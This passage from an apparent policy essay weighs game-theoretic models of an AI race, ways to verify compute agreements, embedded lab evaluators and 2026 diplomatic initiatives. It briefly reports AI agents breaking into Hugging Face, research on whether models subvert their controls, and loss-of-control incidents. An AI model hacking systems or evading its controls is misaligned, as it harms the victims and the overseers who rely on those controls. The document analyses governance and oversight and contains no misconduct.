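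Would self-interest ever lead the two leading powers to stop? *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to look for conditions in which it would. Older models often treated the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. More recent work by Katzke and Futerman, and by Young, treats it as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to stop if it is confident that the other will too. Which of these is right depends largely on how likely a government thinks it is to lose control of the system. For example, let winning the race be worth 10, a mutual halt 4, and loss of control −20. If the chance of losing control is p, racing against a rival that has stopped is worth

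10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p,

which is less than 4 once p is above 20%. These values are invented, but they show why the same treaty could look sensible to one government and foolish to another. A government that puts the risk at 5% would break the agreement if it thought it could get away with it, so it would have to face a real prospect of being caught.

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without some way to detect and stop violations, and they see the threat of sabotage as the way to achieve one. MIRI's Abecassis has come close to the same position from the opposite side of the debate. He would draw the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where violations are easier to see and there is more time to respond. A ban enforced this way would also be a form of deterrence and would be more likely to work than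 MAIM's later red line, but it would stop many useful systems along with the dangerous ones.

The designs ask very different things of the two countries that would have to accept them:

| Design | What the United States would give up | What China would give up |
|---|---|---|
| US state programme | Public money and some of its companies' independence, but nothing to other states | Nothing by agreement, though it would have to live with a US lead or try to stop it |
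| Mutual sabotage (MAIM) | A bid for sole superintelligence, and some secrecy and protection for its data centres | The same |
| CERN-style laboratory | Money, researchers and sole ownership of the results | The same, if it joined |
| Intelsat for AGI | Sole control of major decisions, half of the project's computing sites, and separate frontier training | Independent frontier training and any claim to equal control, if it joined or wanted good standing |
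| MAGIC | Its companies' frontier models and their commercial lead | Its own frontier models and the chance to overtake the United States |
| Ban | Superintelligence, and the advantage it hoped to gain from leading | Superintelligence, and the chance to overtake |
| Conditional ban | Frontier training until others agreed that it was safe | The same, while it was still behind |
| Slower pace | Part of its lead, and some of its companies' privacy | Some speed if it joined, otherwise nothing |

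## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

A state that gave up AGI, or agreed to build it only under certain conditions, would want to know whether its rivals had done the same. Proposals for checking start with AI chips, which only a few factories can make. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification, it helps to know where the chips are, how people use them, and what the AI trained on them can do.

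Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add the problem of secret work. In their scheme, every organisation with thousands of AI chips confidentially declares what it owns and what it runs. An inspector then has four things to establish:

- the declared work happened as described;
- it obeyed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale work;
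- no large undeclared data centres exist.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose whichever check was easiest to evade, so its chance of being caught is roughly the detection rate of the weakest check. If three checks would each catch a violation 90% of the time and the fourth only 30%, that chance is about 30%. Using several methods within the same check raises its detection rate. For example, three independent methods that each work half the time would together catch 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, of violations.

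Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the example at the end of the previous section, a government that put the risk of losing control at 5% valued breaking a mutual halt at 8.5 and keeping it at 4. If getting caught would reduce its payoff to 0, it should keep the agreement once the chance of getting caught is above 1 − 4/8.5, or about 53%.

### The methods and how ready they are

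*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by whether they require little or no access to the suspected country, its permission to enter, or rules about the hardware itself. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated how long many such methods would take to design and put in place. They assumed political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they have low confidence in most of the figures. The time estimates below are theirs.

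| Method | What it observes | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns chips and where they should be | Chips sold before it began | Under 1 year |
| Data-centre inspection | Which chips are present, and whether any leave | What the chips compute; undeclared sites | Under 1 year for counting chips; under 2 for joint monitoring of entrances |
| Satellites | Construction and heat | The difference between AI and other computing | Under 1 year |
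| Power and network sensors | Signs of how hard chips are working | The exact work | 1–3 years |
| Re-running parts of a training record | Whether the declared run produced the model | Work left out of the record | Needs research and a data centre both sides trust |
| Location checks by chips | Roughly where a chip is | Chips without a secure identity | 2–4 years |
| Secure units attached to chips | What a chip is doing | Chips that never receive a unit | 2–5 years |
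| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and decisions | Whatever the company withholds; other projects | Pilots since autumn 2026 |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Cheating that insiders know about | Cheating that no insider reveals | Ready now, with unknown reliability |

A register is easiest to keep for new chips, since the most advanced ones come from fewer than 20 plants. The plants would record each chip, and owners would report each sale. Export licences would help stop chips from reaching states outside the system if several countries agreed on a common list. Older chips are harder to register. Millions were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and the two knew of no central record of those chips.

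Inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the register, install cameras and watch the entrances. American and Soviet inspectors did something similar outside each other's missile plants. These methods use existing technology but require the host's consent.

Satellites can look for secret data centres without a country's consent, and electricity use can help narrow the search. A hundred thousand Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that there are only about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. But there are thousands or tens of thousands above one megawatt, and most of them do not house AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips, and think searching for secret data centres may work only for very large ones, such as those with more than 50,000 chips.

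Methods built into the hardware could reveal far more. Some existing chips, including the H100, have "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Nobody has shown that this would withstand an attack by a powerful state. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, warn that new on-chip features would take years to spread, and that nobody can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They are more hopeful about separate devices, such as ones in the network cables between chips, and think people might design and install these within months.

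Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about these devices. The most thorough network taps would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary equipment, and precise measurements might require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. The two groups agree more about the whole system than about its parts. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

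To be ready by the time AI systems can do month-long tasks, work that takes five years would have had to begin when their time horizons were about 18 seconds, if horizons double every four months, or 26 minutes, if they double every seven (see Section 4). OpenAI's o3 was already well past both in 2025. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to depend at first on registers, inspectors, intelligence agencies and informants.

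### One training run from declaration to finding

Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare any training run above 10^25 operations and to have the model tested for hacking ability before release. A company declares a run on 25,000 H100-class chips lasting 58 days, or about 5 million seconds. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total is

25,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 5 × 10^6 = 5 × 10^25 operations.

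To declare its code, data and model, the company keeps the files and gives the inspectors a "cryptographic commitment" to each, which is a short string computed from the file. The string does not reveal what is in the file, but if the company later produced a different file, its string would not match the original.

Inspectors visit the site, count 30,000 chips and check a sample against the register. The company has declared that it used the other 5,000 chips to answer customers' queries.

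**The re-run.** The company sends the files to a neutral data centre, which both sides built and guard so that neither can take the other's data. Computers there check that the files match the strings, then repeat randomly chosen parts of the training. If the record has 1,000 segments and the inspectors repeat 30, they have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of picking at least one false segment when 10% are false, but only a 26% chance when 1% are. Repeating this 3% would occupy 750 similar chips for the full 58 days. A match does not yet prove that the record is genuine, because researchers are still developing tests that would reliably expose a fabricated one.

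Thirty thousand chips running for 58 days provide 1.74 million chip-days to account for. If power meters can measure the chips' use only to within 5%, as many as 87,000 chip-days could be unexplained, enough for about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is well below this treaty's threshold of 10^25, so the inspectors can accept it. Under the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty, the same margin of error could hide a violation.

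**The tests.** The neutral data centre runs the hacking tests on the model it has just identified. This establishes that the inspectors have tested the right model, but the results may not show how it would behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that results apply outside the test settings. The treaty would also have to specify the harness, because scores can depend heavily on it, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

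The inspectors report that the evidence fits the declaration, contradicts it, or is inconclusive. For inconclusive cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: ask for an explanation, investigate, demand more intrusive checks, pause the chips temporarily, and impose partial penalties. States could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

### How much could stay hidden

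Now suppose the world has five million H100-class chips, almost certainly too low a figure for late 2026, and that inspectors find 99% of them. The other 50,000 could perform, in a year,

50,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 = 6.3 × 10^26 operations,

more than six times California's threshold. If inspectors found 99.9%, the hidden chips could still do 6.3 × 10^25. A limit of 10^24 is hopeless to enforce by counting alone, since about 80 chips could reach it in a year.

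This is a worst case because it assumes that one project has all the missing chips, when many would be broken, idle or recorded incorrectly. Fifty thousand chips in one place would also draw about 65 megawatts, so an intelligence agency would have a fair chance of noticing them. A register and a search for large sites therefore complement each other, but neither would do much to help find a group of only 80 chips.

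Algorithmic progress makes this worse every year. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the earlier example, it falls to an eighth in two years. The amount of work chips do per watt has also been growing by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Together these trends would cut the electricity needed to about a twentieth in two years, so a project that needed 65 megawatts would need about three.

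Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't keep any given AI ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use it to monitor the most advanced systems, so that governments could understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This approach makes sense if the danger is a new kind of cyberattack, which defenders can prepare for. It is much weaker for a ban on superintelligence, because if one uncontrolled system could be fatal, a delay helps only if people use it to learn how to control such systems. States could extend the delay by limiting chip production, but this would place a heavy burden on everyone who uses chips for other purposes.

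Many small sites are harder to monitor than a few large ones, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to train one model across several sites with little loss. But a violation spread over more sites would involve more people and purchases. If each site had an independent 10% chance of being discovered in a year, a single site would escape notice 90% of the time, but ten sites would all escape notice only about 35% of the time. This advantage for inspectors shrinks if small sites are each harder to find.

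Inference, the everyday running of a finished model, is a separate problem because an agent can do harm without any new training. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a few closely guarded and monitored data centres. They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could answer text queries efficiently but not contribute efficiently to a large training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, includes such limits and would have chips switched off where inspectors could not otherwise be sure of compliance. However, limiting connections would not show inspectors what the permitted queries were for.

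The political objection to inspection is that it exposes secrets. The neutral data centre is meant to prevent this, though less sensitive information may not need such protection. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, and the location of a data centre is hardly more sensitive. Military AI is harder to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a "very limited" degree today, and to a "limited" degree even after five years' work. A treaty would probably have to exempt much military use, and states would then worry about what their rivals were doing under the exemption.

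### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the nuclear agency's methods one by one, looking for lessons for AI. A fairly clear lesson from the agency's history is that inspectors have been much better at checking what a state declares than at finding what it leaves undeclared.

In 1992 North Korea declared a small quantity of separated plutonium, but the agency's analysis of samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. This was a success for technical inspection, although, as Section 5 noted, it did not prevent a bomb. Iraq, however, ran a secret weapons programme throughout the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, and the agency learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. An Iranian opposition group revealed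 the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that the government had never declared to the agency.

After Iraq, the agency gained wider access in states that agreed to it, and began testing surfaces for tiny particles of nuclear material. AI development leaves no evidence as useful as those particles. Scher and Thiergart point out that lost or stolen chips would be hard to tell from other computers at a distance, and a finished model is only a file. An AI inspectorate should therefore expect to monitor declared data centres well but be worse at finding hidden ones, probably worse than its nuclear counterpart. Baker and colleagues note that the nuclear agency often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and they would rather leave spying to states than empower an international body to do it.

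### People inside the companies

Informants may matter even more for AI, because training a frontier model takes many people. Public credits list 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose anonymous reporting, rewards, and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. Employees would also need to see some of their employer's declarations to recognise false ones. The method will become less effective if AI takes over more of the research and fewer people know what is being done.

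Employees need protection as much as they need the opportunity to report. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and a reporting programme cannot work if employees are afraid.

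Embedded evaluators, the outsiders whom Dario Amodei promised in September to bring into Anthropic, are the closest thing so far to resident inspectors. Anthropic's first partner was Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years, and that there were no standards yet for what evaluators could see or how they should report it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

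The next dispute was over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Six METR staff received offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six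 METR researchers employee-level access*, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These terms are a clear improvement on those of METR's earlier reviews, though other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety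 agreement with four firms*.

This access is much narrower than what METR has at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo interviews, and that METR's assessment is less extensive than the one METR proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised. That seems right,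 since few employees need approval before a serious conversation with a colleague.

Even with generous access, outside evaluators may have more material than they can read themselves. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The evaluators also cannot compel a company to do anything, whereas a court can order it to produce documents it would prefer to withhold. In the week OpenAI announced its pilots, California's attorney general sued the company over what he described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

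For a treaty, the larger problem is who chooses the evaluators. A Chinese official would have little reason to trust an American nonprofit that an American company had invited in, and an American official would feel the same about a Chinese nonprofit invited by a Chinese company. Each government would therefore want a say in who inspects. The pilots could still show what access an inspector needs and which redactions are reasonable.

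## Which states would take part, and on what terms

Most countries have no frontier AI developer to inspect. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States and China have 90% of the computing capacity in the world's 500 largest AI clusters, so most frontier training would continue even if every other country banned it. The other countries still have things the two leaders want. Their businesses buy AI services, a few of these countries make the machines and materials used to produce advanced chips, and together they have nearly all the votes in the UN General Assembly.

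### What each kind of state stands to gain

Consider a leading state, a close rival and a state without frontier models. In Section 6's example, winning the race was worth 10, a mutual halt 4 and loss of control −20. Suppose that the risk of losing control is 5% if one state races and 10% if both do, because they hurry. The leader wins a two-sided race 60% of the time, and someone else's victory is worth nothing to the losers. The third state values a halt at 2. A state that races alone then gets 8.5, as in Section 7, and the leader in a two-sided race gets

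0.9 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 3.4.

| Outcome | Leader | Rival | State without frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the leader races | 8.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Only the rival races | −1 | 8.5 | −1 |
| Both race | 3.4 | 1.6 | −2 |

These values are invented, but many others would give the same pattern. The leader and the rival both prefer a mutual halt to a race, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Without inspection, they both race, which is the outcome in the bottom row.

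In Section 7, a state that would get nothing if caught cheating was deterred once its chance of being caught passed about 53%. With inspections that reliable, both sides keep an agreement once they have one, but a state that expects the other to race openly will still race. In the terms of Section 6, inspection turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, and someone still has to make the first offer.

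A leader that puts its chance of winning above two-thirds will refuse to sign, however good the inspectors are. At 70% instead of 60%, for example, an open race is worth 4.3 to it, and it refuses. The threshold would be higher for a leader that sees a greater risk of losing control, because that risk makes the race worth less.

The third state's promise not to build AGI changes none of these numbers, but its choice of where to buy AI might. Suppose that the states without frontier models refuse to buy AI from any country that races, and that this lowers the racer's payoff by 1. The confident leader's payoff from an open race is then 3.3, so it would prefer the halt. A state caught cheating gets −1 instead of 0, so the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 53% to 47%.

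A boycott also hurts the countries that take part. If a country loses 0.5 by going without the best models and gains 4 when a race becomes a halt, it benefits from joining only if its own membership raises the chance of a halt by more than 12.5 percentage points. The European Union might believe its membership would do that. Barbados could not, and would do better to leave the boycott to others unless membership brought it something else, such as access to models or help with testing them. The example also pessimistically assumes that the third state gains nothing from another's success. Many governments expect to gain a lot from buying the winner's products, and the more they expect to gain, the less likely they are to join a boycott.

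### The Norwegian-Finnish call

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They and their co-signatories want companies to test models before deployment and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

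Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The call itself is much more modest than the comparison suggests. It creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and makes no test compulsory, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out.

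The duty to convene states is the most original part. None of the institutions in Section 5 had a fixed point at which governments would have to meet, and states can agree to meet without giving up any power. But someone has to notice that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic may have taken almost four months to recognise such a crossing in its own models, and a UN body would find out only if the company or the US government told it.

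Published counts of the signatories differ because the call stayed open to new signatories. The first list has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, since both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. It includes Germany and the Netherlands, which matter to chip manufacturing, as well as Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It does not include Britain, France, or the two states whose developers the call mainly concerns, the United States and China. By 20 November the total had reached 32 states and the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

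### What Washington, Beijing and Singapore want

Two days after the call, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, responded by telling the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". The administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he saw no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures, and that he advised other countries to regulate AI through their own legislatures.

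This is roughly how the confident leader in the example would talk. But Kratsios rejected global control, not all agreements, and within days his government agreed to set up an incident channel with China. The administration seems willing to make arrangements with a single rival if it can leave them at will, but unwilling to join a body in which other countries could outvote it.

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN, and opposed exclusive groups and technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

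These proposals suit a state in second place. Universal bodies would give China many friendly votes, and a norm against technological barriers would count against American chip controls. That doesn't make the proposals insincere, and in the example the rival gains more from a halt than the leader does. But they focus on cooperation and access. They leave open whether China would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, which an AGI agreement would need most.

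Singapore made the most specific proposal of any small state. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 27 September that countries should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he also thought they might need an institution that sets technical standards, like the International Telecommunication Union, and carries out verification, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought it was too late to call for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money companies have at stake.

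Balakrishnan named a lack of trust between countries as the main obstacle. He wanted to start with work that requires less trust, such as comparable test methods and quick reports of serious incidents, and he insisted that every country have a meaningful role, regardless of its wealth, weapons or AI models. After the speech, however, he told reporters that it was too early to conclude that a convention was necessary.

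### The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit

President Emmanuel Macron brought companies into the same agreement as states. On 9 November he held a meeting in Paris, partly by video, that produced Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) sets out the commitments:

- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and will publish the results that are not sensitive.
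- They will strengthen early warning of serious incidents, and governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.
- Developers will disclose known risks, open their models to qualified independent experts and create ways to shut them down. Governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The promise on liability is the most useful one to a country without AI developers, because it might let people harmed by a foreign company's AI agent claim compensation. So far it is only a promise to clarify liability. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gives no timetable or sanctions.

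*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, China and the United States had not signed, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a country's market, which would make the Call enforceable if governments adopted the requirement.

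allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He spoke by video to a summit in Bridgetown, which the UN and Barbados hosted on 23 November. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. Arab News quotes him as asking states to develop it "within the next year".

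Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it was "not a treaty" or regulation. According to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), Guterres also ruled out a single model for everyone and asked for comparable assessments and common terms. The summit's organisers planned no negotiated outcome and left out military uses.

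Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the United States had planned to send a senior diplomat and the UN expected Chinese experts. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

Small states got more attention in Bridgetown than they usually do. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that they often have no say in rules that affect them. When asked, she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" for foreign models, which she wanted to make a condition of sale. The switch would help if a model that Barbadian hospitals relied on began to misbehave. It would not stop an agent that hacked a bank from a server in another country and had no customers in Barbados. For that case,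 she would need the liability rule and a court that could enforce it.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two leading states had meanwhile opened their own talks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, observed that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their September summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement. They did agree to a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI".

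A channel between the US and Chinese governments could matter a great deal if one side mistook an AI incident for an attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who imagined AI agents getting into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not deliberate. A phone call would help if the caller knew what had happened. But OpenAI's monitoring flagged the Hugging Face attack about a week after it began, so in a similar case the White House might have nothing to report for days.

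In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. Neither government had publicly defined an incident, so it was unclear whether a stolen model would count. On 2 and 3 November, defence officials had also held the first meeting of a separate working group on crisis communication, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

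Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If his account is accurate, this goes further than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. The Chinese account was vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to be kept under human control, but does not mention a military promise. Limits on military AI are also among the hardest rules to verify.

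It is unclear whether the dialogue, due in November, took place. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

### A US-China agreement first

An agreement between Washington and Beijing could stop most of the race without anyone else's consent, which neither of the other routes can do. It would also need the fewest signatures, and any parts about weapons could remain secret. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the talks, thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. In the example, the same confidence makes the leader less willing to accept a halt, and Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. Notifying each other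 of incidents and sharing test methods are more realistic, because neither would require the leader to give up its advantage.

Even a full halt by the two countries would not stop development elsewhere. Other countries have 10% of capacity. In Section 7's example of five million chips, that share would be 500,000 chips, enough for about 6 × 10^27 operations a year, or six times the outside estimate for Anthropic's Mythos. Much of this hardware probably belongs to American companies, which Washington could restrain, but a wealthy third state could still buy the hardware to compete during the halt.

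Smaller states object that two governments would write rules for everyone, and they have a recent example. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. A Singaporean company may therefore need Washington's permission to buy chips that an American competitor in Singapore can buy freely. A US-China agreement on AGI would probably need many more controls of this kind, which could easily also protect the two countries' lead.

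### A coalition that uses market access

A coalition could begin without either superpower, and the EU has in a sense begun already, because its AI Act applies to any company that sells there. How much a coalition could demand depends on what refusal would cost a developer. Suppose a company has revenue of $60 billion a year, including $12 billion from the coalition's countries, and keeps half of that $12 billion after the cost of serving customers. Leaving those countries would cost it $6 billion a year. The company would accept outside testing instead, because testing is much cheaper. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on embedded evaluation over five years, or about $200 million a year.

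The company would not accept a halt in frontier training, because a competitor might then take the other $48 billion of its revenue. Market access is therefore a good way to obtain testing, incident reports, liability and shutdown mechanisms, but a poor way to stop anyone from building AGI. It gives no leverage over a government programme that sells nothing. It also would not reach a model that a company uses only internally, unless the coalition applied its conditions to the whole company instead of to each product. Washington might also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding chips.

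The supply chain offers stronger leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the Norwegian-Finnish call and the Paris Call. Refusing to supply new machines would eventually slow every frontier developer. But ASML depends on American parts, so the United States could resist. Neither call contains a threat to withhold machines.

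Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that a global agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. He says the EU and the US government could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). This is partly right. The EU's powers over general-purpose models have been in force since August, and it can use them without any other state's agreement. But, as explained in Section 3, anti-hacking laws mostly require intent, and European law leaves out research models.

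This route offers the least to countries with small markets. If Barbados excluded OpenAI, the company would barely be affected, but Barbados would lose access to OpenAI's best models. A small country could gain bargaining power by joining a coalition, but the larger members would write the conditions, and companies might decide that complying in a poor country isn't worth the expense. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states might take different approaches to monitoring models. If those approaches differ too much, each state will have only its own market to bargain with.

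### Universal negotiation through the UN

A universal process can do little to restrain a developer whose government refuses to take part, and the United States plainly refused. But it can bring in new countries, and Guterres said that 111 of those at the UN's first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI. If so many countries agreed on what counts as a serious incident and how to compare test results, that would be useful to everyone, and it could give the US-China channel the definitions it lacks.

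The UN could also reduce harm without regulating the developers. Gill cited World Bank figures that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams and low-income countries have six. More teams would limit the damage from a runaway agent, no matter who built it. Local testing would also help, because the UN's scientific panel reports that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

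Most small states prefer this route, and they complain mainly that others do not pay for it. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI capacity and is seeking initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung reports that the Bridgetown declaration names no donors and contains no firm financial commitments. Participants also suggested regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This is only an idea so far. Governments that came for chips and money may lose interest in safety rules if they get neither.

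Speed is the other weakness. Shortly before Bridgetown, after years of talks in Geneva, states negotiating on autonomous weapons agreed only to keep talking until 2028. Guterres's one-year deadline is much more ambitious, though a non-binding framework is much easier to agree on. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow in that year from 16 hours to 128, or about three-quarters of a working month.

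## The case for building institutions before AGI arrives

Governments could probably agree on a non-binding framework within a year, but a treaty with inspectors would take much longer, and AGI might come first. Jerome Glenn made this argument around the time of ChatGPT's release, writing that an international AGI treaty and a system to enforce it might take "ten, twenty, or more years", while some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty. He concluded that work should begin as soon as possible.

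Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AGI may arrive within some period.
2. Effective institutions take as long as that to build, or longer.
3. Some harms of a badly governed transition cannot be undone.
4. Institutions built early would reduce those harms.
5. Work on them should therefore begin now.

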